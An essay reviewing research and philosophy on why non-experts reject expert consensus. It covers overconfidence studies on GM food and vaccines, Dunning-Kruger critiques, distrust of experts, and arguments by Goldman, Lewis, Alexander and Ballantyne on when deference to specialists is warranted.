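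Now suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. Johnson and colleagues assume that the crash and the smoke together have a probability of 1 if the wings and engine failed, but only 1 in 10,000 if the landing system failed. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of these two figures:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

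The simple explanation was much more probable at first because it assumed less. But it could not explain the smoke, so the complex explanation is now ten times as probable as the simple one.

A proposal works only if everything it depends on goes right, including things its author has never heard of, so a short description doesn't make it more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan depends on six independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met. The plan then has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of success. An outsider who knows about only two of the conditions would estimate 0.9², or 81%, in effect assuming that the other four are certain to be met. An engineer who lists all six takes longer to describe the plan but assumes less.

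Some proposals do depend on fewer things than current practice does, and they deserve credit for it, but you can't tell which ones they are from the length of their descriptions. For example, "put a heap of sand on it" and "staple two cores together" are both short descriptions, the first of a preload and the second of a new processor.

### The story about the experts

When an answer looks obvious, experts who don't use it start to look at fault. In *The Simplicity Assumption*, Kling recalls talking to an acquaintance a few days after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. The acquaintance, who was no logistics expert, thought helicopters could have brought people the supplies they needed. He concluded that FEMA, the US disaster relief agency, was inept and that President Trump did not care. Kling later looked up the island's population, found it was over three million, and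 compared that with his impression of what a helicopter can carry. He decided the problem was harder than his acquaintance thought. This rough check is a good reason to doubt that helicopters were the whole answer, but it does not show that FEMA did its job well.

Kling draws on an argument by Jeffrey Friedman of the Niskanen Center, a think tank. If the solution to a social problem is self-evident, policymakers must know it too, and if they haven't adopted it, they must not want to. Friedman adds that people who reason this way can keep believing that the government would solve every problem if its leaders had the right motives.

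Research on naive realism describes a similar pattern. The psychologists Ross and Ward use the term for people's belief that they see things as they really are, so other rational people should agree with them. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, such people explain disagreement by assuming that the others have seen different information, cannot or will not reason properly from the evidence, or are biased. The first explanation is the kindest, but it is hard to apply to specialists, who usually have more information than the outsider. That leaves poor reasoning and bias, which are close to the two explanations in the conversation about solar cars.

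The evidence that laypeople explain disagreement with specialists in this way is indirect. Gehlbach and colleagues note that studies of naive realism often concern well-known conflicts, such as those over abortion or between Israelis and Palestinians. Neither side in such conflicts is the recognised authority, so the results make the claim about specialists plausible but do not establish it. Experts are sometimes biased or mistaken, but an outsider who has not established that the proposal would work is wrong to treat the disagreement itself as proof of this.

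Kling's examples are mostly social problems, such as immigration and the cost of health care, but Johnson and colleagues found that people prefer simple explanations less strongly for social events. Both could be right if people accept that a problem has many causes but still expect one measure to fix it. However, Kling relies on anecdotes and slogans, and the experiments asked people to judge explanations, not remedies.

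People who believe the experts are wrong can also see themselves as among the few who know better. Two groups published research in 2017 on whether this is part of the appeal of conspiracy theories. Lantian and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in such theories were more likely to feel they had information about the events that few others had. In two further experiments, researchers increased some participants' need to feel unique and reduced it in others. The first group believed in conspiracy theories more than the second.

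Imhoff and Lamberty found a modest link between conspiracy beliefs and the need to feel unique. They also invented a conspiracy theory, telling some participants that most people in a survey supported it and others that only a minority did. Participants inclined towards conspiracy theories gave it more support when they thought it was a minority view. These results apply most directly to claims that somebody is secretly blocking a better option, and less to the belief that engineers have overlooked something.

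### The jam experiment

Scientific findings can turn into simple stories about what professionals have missed. In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which a shop displayed either 24 kinds of jam or 6. About 3% of the shoppers who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the small one. Popular accounts took this to show that choice is stressful and puts customers off. *Cocktail party ideas* quotes the writer Jamie Brandon, who points out that large supermarkets still sell a huge range of jam and asks whether they have heard of the experiment.

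In a passage Brandon quotes from *Uncontrolled*, Jim Manzi notes that the whole inference rests on the sale of 35 jars. He argues that if the result held generally enough to guide economic or social policy, many shops could drop 75% of their products and increase their sales by 900%. The original researchers were careful about how far their result applied, but popularisers generalised from a single coupon promotion, in one shop on two Saturdays, to all jam, then to all shops, and finally to the benefits of choice to society. According to Manzi, about fifty later experiments in different settings cast serious doubt on the general claim.

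The 900% figure somewhat overstates the original result. It compares only the shoppers who stopped, and 60% stopped at the large display against 40% at the small one, so the small display made about seven times as many sales per passer-by. Someone could also believe that shops offer too much choice and expect a much smaller gain. Manzi's objection would still have force if the promised gain were only 10%, because a supermarket chain could cheaply test a smaller range in a few shops and would have a strong reason to do so.

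Manzi expects any rule that predicts sales to come with many conditions. In his example, renaming a chain's QwikMart stores FastMart might raise sales only in high-income neighbourhoods on busy roads, and only if painting closes each shop for no more than two days. Nobody is likely to know all these conditions before testing, and a rule that works one year may fail the next because competitors have changed their promotions or the economy has weakened. The popular version of the jam experiment left out such conditions, which made it look as though supermarkets had overlooked an easy way to sell more.

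## Do people reject expert consensus from overconfidence or from distrust?

One of the two men who discussed solar cars called the engineers idiots, which implies that he understood the problem better than they did. The other blamed the oil companies, which requires no knowledge of engineering. Researchers have similar explanations for why people reject expert consensus on vaccines, genetically modified (GM) food or the climate. Some argue that opponents overestimate what they know. Others argue that opponents follow the groups they belong to, or distrust experts, sometimes with good cause.

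Overconfidence and distrust are compatible explanations. To defer to a specialist, a person has to believe that the specialist knows more and is honest, and people can lose either belief or both.

### Opponents who feel well informed

Much of the case for overconfidence rests on Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. GM food is a good test because scientists and the public disagree so widely about it. In a Pew survey, 88% of scientists thought it safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The researchers asked 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7. Participants then rated their own understanding of GM food on a scale adapted from Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth. Finally, they judged 15 statements about science, including one about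 whether electrons are smaller than atoms and five about genetics. Confident answers earned three points if right and lost three if wrong.

With each step up the opposition scale, the average test score fell by 1.35 points and self-rated understanding rose by 0.26 of a point. The strongest opponents therefore scored about 8 points lower than the mildest on a test running from −45 to 45, and rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The trend is clear but weak, with correlations of roughly −0.21 for test scores and 0.29 for self-ratings. Opposition accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores and less than 9% of the variation in self-ratings, so many strong opponents must have known more than many supporters did.

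Fernbach and colleagues found the same pattern for gene therapy, even after accounting for education. In France and Germany, stronger opponents also felt better informed and scored lower on the test, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. In a 2005 European survey, opponents of GM food scored significantly lower in 20 of 25 countries, which supports the link between opposition and lower knowledge.

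The test and the self-rating may cover different things. A person who has read a lot about seed patents and herbicides may feel well informed about GM food without knowing anything about electrons. The researchers partly answer this objection by showing that the five genetics questions alone gave nearly the same result. In a follow-up, 73% of respondents also gave food safety or health as their main reason for concern, which makes biology relevant. But someone can understand genetics well without knowing how regulators test a new crop.

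*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) extended the research to seven issues: climate change, GM food, nuclear power, vaccination, homeopathy, evolution and the Big Bang. One of its five studies covered COVID-19 vaccines, and another covered measures against COVID-19 such as masks and distancing. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus again scored lowest on objective knowledge but rated their own knowledge highest.

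People risk nothing by overrating their own knowledge, so some opponents may do it just to defend their position. Researchers in one study therefore offered people a choice between a small certain payment and a bet that they would score above average on the knowledge questions. People with stronger opposition were more willing to bet. This suggests that they believed their self-ratings, though a taste for gambling could also contribute.

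The pattern was weaker on politically divided issues, and climate change is the clearest exception. When Fernbach and colleagues gave another 499 people the same survey about climate change, neither test scores nor self-rated understanding varied significantly with opposition to the consensus.

Naked Capitalism's *Knowledge Overconfidence* (2022), a blog post about the study by Light and colleagues, accepts that the gaps between scientists and the public are real. It objects that professionals have traditionally explained such gaps by calling working people stupid. The researchers' claim is different, because a clever person can still overrate what they know about one subject. But the objection is a fair warning that readers may use the finding to call people stupid.

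An earlier American survey seems to contradict the pattern. McFadden (2016), in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, found that people with more perceived knowledge and people with more actual knowledge were both more likely to accept that GM crops are safe. The results for perceived knowledge conflict mostly because McFadden defined it differently. He asked people how far they agreed that scientific research supported a belief about the safety of GM food, so he measured their judgement of the research rather than of their own understanding.

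The main evidence on vaccines comes from *Knowing less but presuming more* (Motta, Callaghan and Sylvester, 2018), which asked 1,310 American adults to compare their knowledge of the causes of autism with that of doctors and scientists. About 36% thought they knew at least as much as doctors, and 34% at least as much as scientists. These beliefs were most common among people who did badly on a test about autism. People who held them were more opposed to mandatory vaccination and more supportive of giving non-experts, such as celebrities, a role in making policy.

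Part of this result is circular. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* that the autism test included a question about the discredited link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Anyone who believes in that link will get that question wrong and will probably oppose the vaccine, so the test partly measured the attitude it was meant to explain. But this does not explain why so many people rated themselves as highly as doctors.

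### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), Lackner, Francisco and colleagues measured overconfidence without relying on self-ratings, using four large surveys covering 30 years in Europe and the United States. Respondents could answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to questions of scientific fact, and the researchers treated a wrong answer in place of "don't know" as a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes towards science.

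An early version of the work, Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, sets out the reasoning with data from 84,469 interviews in 34 countries. Let k be the share of 13 questions that a person answers correctly. The researchers assume that positive attitudes rise in a straight line with k, and they fit a curve for confidence, c = −k² + 2k + 0.1. Negative attitudes then follow the product

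c × (1 − positive attitude).

If the positive attitude equals k, this product is largest at about k = 0.39, or five right answers out of 13. People who know very little would have the most to object to, but they seldom commit to an opinion. As people know more, they commit more readily but have fewer objections.

The peak depends on how the researchers treat people without an opinion. When they counted only those who agreed or disagreed, agreement that knowing about science is unimportant in daily life fell steadily as knowledge rose. Agreement peaked in the middle only when they included neutral and "don't know" answers. So the least knowledgeable people agreed less often than the middle group because many of them had no view, not because they were especially friendly to science.

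The measure of overconfidence has a similar weakness, because guessing can put people in the middle group. Someone who knows none of the answers and guesses at all 13 questions will on average get six or seven right and the rest wrong. An equally ignorant person who always chooses "don't know" will get none right and none wrong. The first person counts as moderately knowledgeable and very overconfident, though the two differ only in their willingness to guess. According to LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), an announcement from the Portuguese institute that led the work, the researchers also ran a new survey and used two direct measures of confidence. These also showed confidence growing faster than knowledge, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result.

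Fernbach and Motta found the strongest opposition among people who knew least, and Francisco and colleagues suggest several reasons why the European surveys showed a different pattern. GM food and vaccines attract committed opponents and a great deal of false information, while the European surveys asked mostly about science in general and ended in 2005, before social media spread. Committed opponents may also know the answer scientists would give but refuse to give it, which would make them look more ignorant on a knowledge test than they are.

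### A pattern that arithmetic can produce

Researchers on both sides of this dispute cite the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they thought they had done. The students with the lowest scores overestimated their performance the most. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the insight to notice this.

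Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, trace a long series of objections to Dunning and Kruger's explanation of the effect. An early objection combines two facts. Most people think they are better than average, and their estimates of their own scores are only loosely related to their real scores. Because the relationship is loose, people with extreme scores tend to give estimates closer to the middle, a pattern called regression to the mean.

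Suppose the average score on a test is 50, but people on average guess that they scored 60, and their guesses rise by only one point for every five points of real score. Everyone described below follows this rule.

| Real score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56 | +26 |
| 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 70 | 64 | −6 |

The lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, though they have no special lack of insight and give the lowest estimates. This happens because the last column is the estimate minus the real score, so a low score automatically makes the overestimate larger.

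Real data can look much like this. McIntosh and colleagues describe a study by Claessens and colleagues in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about COVID-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but all groups rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. Subtracting scores from self-ratings makes the bottom quarter look overconfident by 35 percentage points and the top quarter by only 15. But when the visitors rated how certain they were of each answer, the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best.

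Magnus and Peresetsky add that a scale with fixed ends has a similar effect, because a student who scores near zero has little room to guess too low. Their statistical model, which does not assume that weaker students have less insight, closely matched the exam grades that 665 Moscow students predicted for themselves. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports experiments that measured people's skill and their errors in judging it in separate trials. The pattern remained, but it came overwhelmingly from performance and hardly at all from poor self-insight.

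Researchers still dispute the effect. A reply in The Psychologist defends it with examples from medical residents, chess players and trainee pilots, and a study in which the people worst at spotting false news showed little awareness of their failures. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, challenges an often-cited finding that people misjudge their own intelligence by the same amount at every level of intelligence, arguing that it probably comes from how the data were recoded.

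The narrower question for the studies of expert consensus is whether their results depend on subtracting one score from another. Fernbach and colleagues reported such a difference, which adds little, but their main result does not need it, because self-rated understanding rose with opposition while test scores fell. The rule in the table can't produce this pattern by itself, since it gives the people with the lowest scores the lowest self-ratings. Light and colleagues also measured self-rated and tested knowledge separately. Motta and colleagues subtracted nothing, and the weakness of their study is the overlapping question about vaccines. Lackner and colleagues avoided self-ratings, but their study has the problem with guessing.

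McIntosh and colleagues designed a study to avoid these faults. In January 2022 they tested 537 British adults on biology and reasoning about probability, and asked how confident they were in each answer. People who were more sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines knew less, as in the earlier research. But they were also less confident, the opposite of what the overconfidence account predicts.

This is strong evidence against the popular picture of the vaccine sceptic, with two reservations. Only 24 participants said they would refuse a vaccine, so the study is better evidence about mild doubt than about firm opposition. It also measured confidence in single answers, whereas Fernbach and colleagues asked how well people understood the whole subject. Someone can be unsure of many particular facts and still feel they understand the subject. This is plausible because, in the research on explanatory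 depth, people judged their knowledge of facts more accurately than their understanding of mechanisms.

### Following one's group

Political identity may explain why climate change doesn't fit the pattern for GM food. In the survey by Fernbach and colleagues, people who knew less science were further from the climate consensus among liberals and moderates, but not among conservatives. They also cite an analysis by Drummond and Fischhoff in which conservatives with more scientific knowledge rejected the consensus more strongly, which a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain.

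The legal scholar Dan Kahan's explanation, which he calls cultural cognition, is that people tend to accept factual claims that fit the values of their group, such as a preference for hierarchy or equality, or for individual freedom or collective responsibility. This can serve a person's interests. One voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with their group about it may lose the respect of friends and colleagues.

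Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, tested how values affect whom people accept as experts. They showed Americans a fictional scientist, keeping his excellent credentials the same but varying whether he described a risk, such as climate change or nuclear waste, as high or low. People were much more likely to accept him as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert when his conclusion suited their values.

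People who choose their experts this way may not realise that they are rejecting a consensus. *Does Anyone Know the Answer to that Question?* cites research by Kahan in which cultural values shaped people's beliefs about whether scientists agree on climate change and nuclear waste. *The (im-)moral scientist?* similarly found, in a small sample, that people who agreed with a statement about human-caused warming, vaccines, GM food or evolution also thought that scientists agreed with it more. The influence could run the other way, because some people adopt a view after learning that scientists hold it. But where values do shape the perceived consensus, a person can reject what most specialists think while sincerely claiming to follow them, and without claiming that they missed something.

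Fernbach and colleagues found no significant difference between liberals, moderates and conservatives on GM food, so group identity is a less obvious explanation for opposition to it. Opposition on issues that do not divide people by party must have another explanation.

### Distrust of experts

*Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (Merkley, 2020) proposes that people reject expert consensus out of a general distrust of experts and intellectuals. In American surveys, more distrustful people were more opposed to scientific positions on climate change, nuclear power, GM food and water fluoridation. In an experiment, Merkley told some participants what the experts had concluded. The highly distrustful ones became more opposed to the experts' position, apparently in reaction to the consensus itself.

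Distrust can also take a political form. Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, describe a belief that virtuous ordinary people are in conflict with an academic elite. People who hold it think ordinary people should decide what scientists study, and that common sense is a better guide to truth than academic research. Like overconfidence, this belief leads people to trust lay judgement over expert judgement. But a populist may believe in the wisdom of ordinary people in general without claiming any special knowledge of vaccines or crops.

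Other people distrust experts because of what experts have done. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment from them. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) found that after the study became public, older Black men grew more mistrustful of medicine and had less contact with doctors. A man could avoid doctors for this reason without thinking he knew more medicine than they did. Such distrust may or may not be a reasonable guide to a particular medical question.

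Few studies measure overconfidence and distrust in the same people. *I Did My Own Research* (Vranic, Hromatko and Tonković, 2022) measured both in an online survey in June 2020. People judged whether 16 short logical arguments were valid and then estimated how many they had got right. They also rated their trust in science and their agreement with conspiracy theories about COVID-19, such as the claim that 5G spreads the virus. Of the 859 people who opened the survey, which the abstract gives as the sample, 755 finished it, and the statistics imply that the main analysis used about 680.

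Age, sex, education and place of residence together explained 5% of the variation in conspiracy belief. Conservatism and overconfidence added 3%, and trust in science then added 38%. In the final model, trust had a standardised coefficient of −0.64 and overconfidence only 0.06. Trust entered the analysis last, so the 38% includes only variation that the other factors had left unexplained.

The comparison is nevertheless biased against overconfidence. Vranic and colleagues measured it on logic puzzles, not on knowledge of the pandemic, and calculated it by subtracting people's actual scores from their estimates. Trust had an advantage similar to the one that McIntosh and colleagues criticise in the vaccine research. One of the trust items stated that scientific theories offer weak explanations, and someone who believes that scientists are lying about a virus is likely to agree. Some of the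 38% may therefore reflect one attitude measured twice. Still, these faults probably do not explain all of the large difference between the two coefficients.

McFadden's survey gives a reason to doubt that general distrust of science fully explains why people reject expert consensus. Of 955 Americans, 329 disagreed that GM crops are safe and 168 disagreed that humans are warming the planet. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 58 people would have rejected both, and 64 did. Rejecting one consensus therefore barely predicted rejecting the other. This is one survey on two issues, but it suggests that many people who reject a consensus distrust experts on one subject and accept them on others.

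### Does feeling informed come before opposition?

Almost all of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show that overconfidence causes people to reject a consensus. People might instead feel well informed because they have taken a side. Fernbach and colleagues tested whether people who had just declared strong opposition to GM food felt obliged to claim that they understood it. They got almost the same results when they asked about understanding first. This rules out an effect of question order, but not the possibility that years of opposing GM food had made people feel like experts on it.

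Strong supporters feel well informed too. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, asked 2,051 British adults whether the benefits of genetic science are exaggerated and whether those in charge of it can be trusted. People at both extremes rated their understanding of science more highly than people in the middle did, but only the strongest supporters had the knowledge to justify it. The most negative groups were small, with 47 people on the trust question and 29 on the benefits question, but the result held when the researchers compared groups of equal size.

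Fonseca and colleagues suggest that feeling informed gives people the confidence to take a firm position either way. The reverse fits their data equally well, since people who care about an issue read and argue about it, and may come to feel informed as a result. In both cases, feeling informed helps explain how strongly people hold an opinion, but not why they disagree with the experts.

Some experiments show that opinion and identity can raise people's sense of how much they know. In the study by Frauhammer and Neubaum, comments that matched people's opinions had this effect. *Statisticians React to the News*, from the statistics education association IASE, quotes an experiment in which people with moderately low political expertise rated themselves as more knowledgeable when the researchers made them think about their party. Neither experiment concerned expert consensus, but both make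 it harder to assume that the feeling of knowledge comes before the opinion or loyalty.

False information could also make people both feel informed and oppose the consensus. Fonseca and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that only GM tomatoes contain genes. This person could reasonably worry that the genes might pass to anyone who eats the tomato, as a pesticide might. The reasoning is sound and only the premise is false, so the person would feel informed, fail a genetics test and oppose GM food without being unusually bad at judging their own competence.

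Distrust raises the same problem of cause and effect. Parents who become convinced that a vaccine harmed their child have to explain why doctors still recommend it, and may decide that the doctors are dishonest. Merkley's experiment avoids part of this problem because it randomized who heard about the consensus, though not who distrusted experts to begin with.

On current evidence, distrust predicts rejection better than overconfidence does, though nobody has shown how much of that link is causal. Overconfidence is too common to explain by itself why people reject some experts and not others. People also overestimate how well they understand zips and bicycles, but they don't oppose the engineers who make them. Light and colleagues chose issues that were already controversial, so their studies cannot show why those issues became controversial while much other expert advice met no organised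 opposition.

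## Is it reasonable for a non-expert to overrule experts?

People's motives for rejecting expert consensus do not determine whether they are right to reject it. Someone who disagrees with specialists out of vanity, for example, may still have a good case. Philosophers and essayists have asked what a non-expert should believe when specialists disagree with one another, or when nearly all of them disagree with the non-expert. Most favour a good deal of deference to specialists, but they differ on how far it should go.

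### Choosing between experts

Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be at least partly blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson can still have other reasons for thinking that one expert has a better case than another. He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert in time to decide between them. The novice may have five sources of evidence about each expert: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, appraisals of their competence, their interests, and their track record.

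Only specialists can check many of the statements in an expert's argument, so a novice can seldom judge the argument directly. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. However, practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

Agreement among other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. To use invented figures, suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. An equally reliable second expert who works independently multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if the second expert always repeats the first one's opinions, the second endorsement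 was certain to follow whether or not the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1, as would the endorsement of anyone else who does the same. A colleague who looks for flaws in the first expert's reasoning before agreeing still adds some evidence, even without being completely independent. Novices rarely know how a field came to agree, so they have trouble judging how much its agreement should count.

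Degrees, licences and other experts' appraisals can't reveal a mistake that a whole profession shares, because they show that its established members thought someone had mastered its methods and basic facts. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who cast serious doubt on the expertise of credentialed mental health professionals.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice would be right to take this difference into account, although it does not prove that the companies distorted anything, because they may have paid mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to detect,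 since the colleagues a novice might consult share it.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse but can see whether the sky goes dark on the day. Someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once a few experts have proved themselves, it makes sense to extend some trust to the people they train or recommend. But novices can seldom get the record they need. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to find out how often an expert witness has been right.

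These tests can justify siding with a minority of specialists if the minority has a better record or fewer reasons to mislead. They help less when an outsider thinks a whole field has missed something, because the specialists' credentials and agreement count against that claim. Even if evidence of bias or a poor record shows that the field is unreliable, the outsider's alternative may still be wrong.

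### One opinion among many

Lewis (2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*) argues that people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person. On most subjects, they would then believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe.

Lewis's main argument concerns two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks the chance is 40%. A bystander who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and would settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they have the same evidence and each is as likely as the other to have misjudged it. If Adam stuck to 80% because he found the shape of the leaves convincing, he would be counting the leaves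 twice, since he already took them into account when he arrived at that figure.

Averaging also cancels out errors. If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average of n guesses is that of a single guess divided by √n, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as one guess. This depends on the kind of independence Goldman asks for. If all 100 people learned the same misconception from the same textbook, averaging does not remove it.

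Lewis compares an outsider to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. An outsider may object that the field is biased or has a bad record. Lewis replies, "How are you better?" Amateur economists can have the same political biases as professional ones, and they know less economics. In his example, a student learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must cost low-paid workers their jobs. Economists disagree about this even though they all know the introductory argument, so they probably also know something the student doesn't.

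One objection Lewis takes seriously is that his view defeats itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject such strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis responds by not applying the rule to itself, which he admits is inelegant.

It can also be hard to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful was possible, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said it was. To choose between them, an outsider has to decide whether the question is about explosives or physics, which requires thinking about the subject itself. Lewis concedes that his rule works less well in such cases, though an outsider could still ask whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists came to agree with them.

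Critics also point to mavericks who turned out to be right. Lewis answers that a rule only has to do better on the whole, and that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right. Even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus seem to him to do better than chance but still be wrong more often than not. He does not give a count of cases to support this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of modesty, thinks that people can learn to recognise where experts are likely to fail.

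The most practical objection to deferring is that if everyone did it, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis therefore suggests keeping two figures, one for how the evidence looks to you and one for what you believe after allowing for everyone else's opinion. Adam can argue for 80% while betting at 60%. It is better to share the first figure, because other people may otherwise count some opinions twice. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after talking to Adam, and Charlie independently arrives at 40%. Someone who averages 80%, 60% and 40% gets 60%, but the average of the three original opinions is about 53%.

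Overruling the experts could mean arguing against their view or believing that they are wrong. The student who asked about Centaur's second core could have argued for it as hard as possible and still thought that the engineers probably knew better. An idea that is probably wrong can also be worth investigating if testing it takes little time or money and success would be valuable.

### Distrusting a convincing argument

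Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives a reason to ignore some arguments altogether. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well supported but could not all be true. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

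If unsound arguments in a field are as likely to convince you as sound ones, being convinced should not change your mind, as in the case of the disciple. It multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 1. Few people are that bad at judging arguments in every field. Someone who is convinced by 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones should multiply the odds by 1.5, which is a reason to change their mind slightly. Alexander ignores arguments only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive reasoning. The research on easy texts suggests that other fields deserve some of the same caution, because easier wording alone can make readers more confident.

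This policy protects false beliefs as well as true ones. In some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, and people there can dismiss it just as Alexander dismisses Velikovsky. Alexander also accepts that people who lack this caution are more likely to fall for quackery or extremism, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. Professors have clever arguments too, so a layperson who distrusts such arguments needs a separate reason to trust professors, such as their track records, which Goldman recommends checking.

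### Experts outside their own field

Experts in related fields seem to have a better claim to overrule specialists, because they have relevant training. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that they often overrate this advantage. He uses "trespassers" for experts who pass judgement in another field without being equipped to. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. When medical researchers tested these treatments and did not find the promised benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

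Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions outside their own field, and objects only when they hold confident opinions on them. By this standard, Pauling was free to propose trials of vitamin C, but not to insist that it worked after the trials had gone against him.

Trespassing is especially easy when a question spans several fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone has mastered all four. The value of SMT also spanned fields, because it depended on both performance and the cost of verification. The architects who judged it on performance alone were trespassing, even though processors were their profession. So the profession that usually handles a problem isn't always qualified to settle it alone. Ballantyne advises people in this position to learn the other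 field, work with someone from it, or become less confident, though he doesn't say by how much.

Trespassers may argue that the other field has nothing useful to add, as most scientists would say of astrology, or that their own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne thinks both defences are occasionally right. But knowing that a field has nothing to add usually requires some knowledge of it, and if the trespassers' evidence settles the matter, it is unclear why specialists are still arguing. He expects the most common defence to be that general skills carry over from one field to another.

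The research he reviews suggests that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In an experiment first done in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. We can't infer much from children's arithmetic about how a physicist would do in medicine. In a more relevant study, Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high-school students conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians of other periods and places did better than the students but worse than specialists in American history. If the same is generally true of experts in neighboring fields, they deserve more trust than laypeople but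 should not expect to do better than the specialists.

Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never settles who sets the boundaries between fields. Specialists mostly certify one another, so a group can claim a subject without having the expertise and then dismiss its critics as trespassers, which Smith calls squatting. Outsiders can check chemists' expertise because chemists make things that visibly work, but many other fields offer no such test. His examples are string theory, whose supporters he accuses of repeatedly promising tests that never came, and a school of macroeconomics whose models he says bore little resemblance to reality. Both judgements are controversial. In each case, he says, much of the effective criticism came from scholars in neighbouring fields who took their case to the public.

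Smith also thinks outsiders bring fresh ideas. He cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to overcome people's reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group's solutions for the other groups were more novel than its solutions for its own. Someone would still have to test the solutions, because novelty is a poor guide to whether they work.

Smith complains that Ballantyne lists the failures of trespassers and ignores their successes. His own list of successes, such as the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics, is no more representative. Much of what he praises is compatible with Ballantyne's advice, which allows people to investigate other fields and acquire expertise in them. But his point about boundaries still matters, because specialists in a field that is in bad shape are likely to call a sound critic incompetent. Outsiders then can't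 rely on the specialists' opinion of their critics and need some evidence from outside the field.

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo focuses on how trespassers use their authority. People are not usually alarmed when an engineer in the family lectures them about politics, since the engineer isn't using a professional reputation to win the argument. Pauling's audience, by contrast, had reason to respect a Nobel laureate and no easy way to tell that he was speaking outside his expertise. This suggests that adjacent experts would do less harm if they said which field they came from and what they had not studied.

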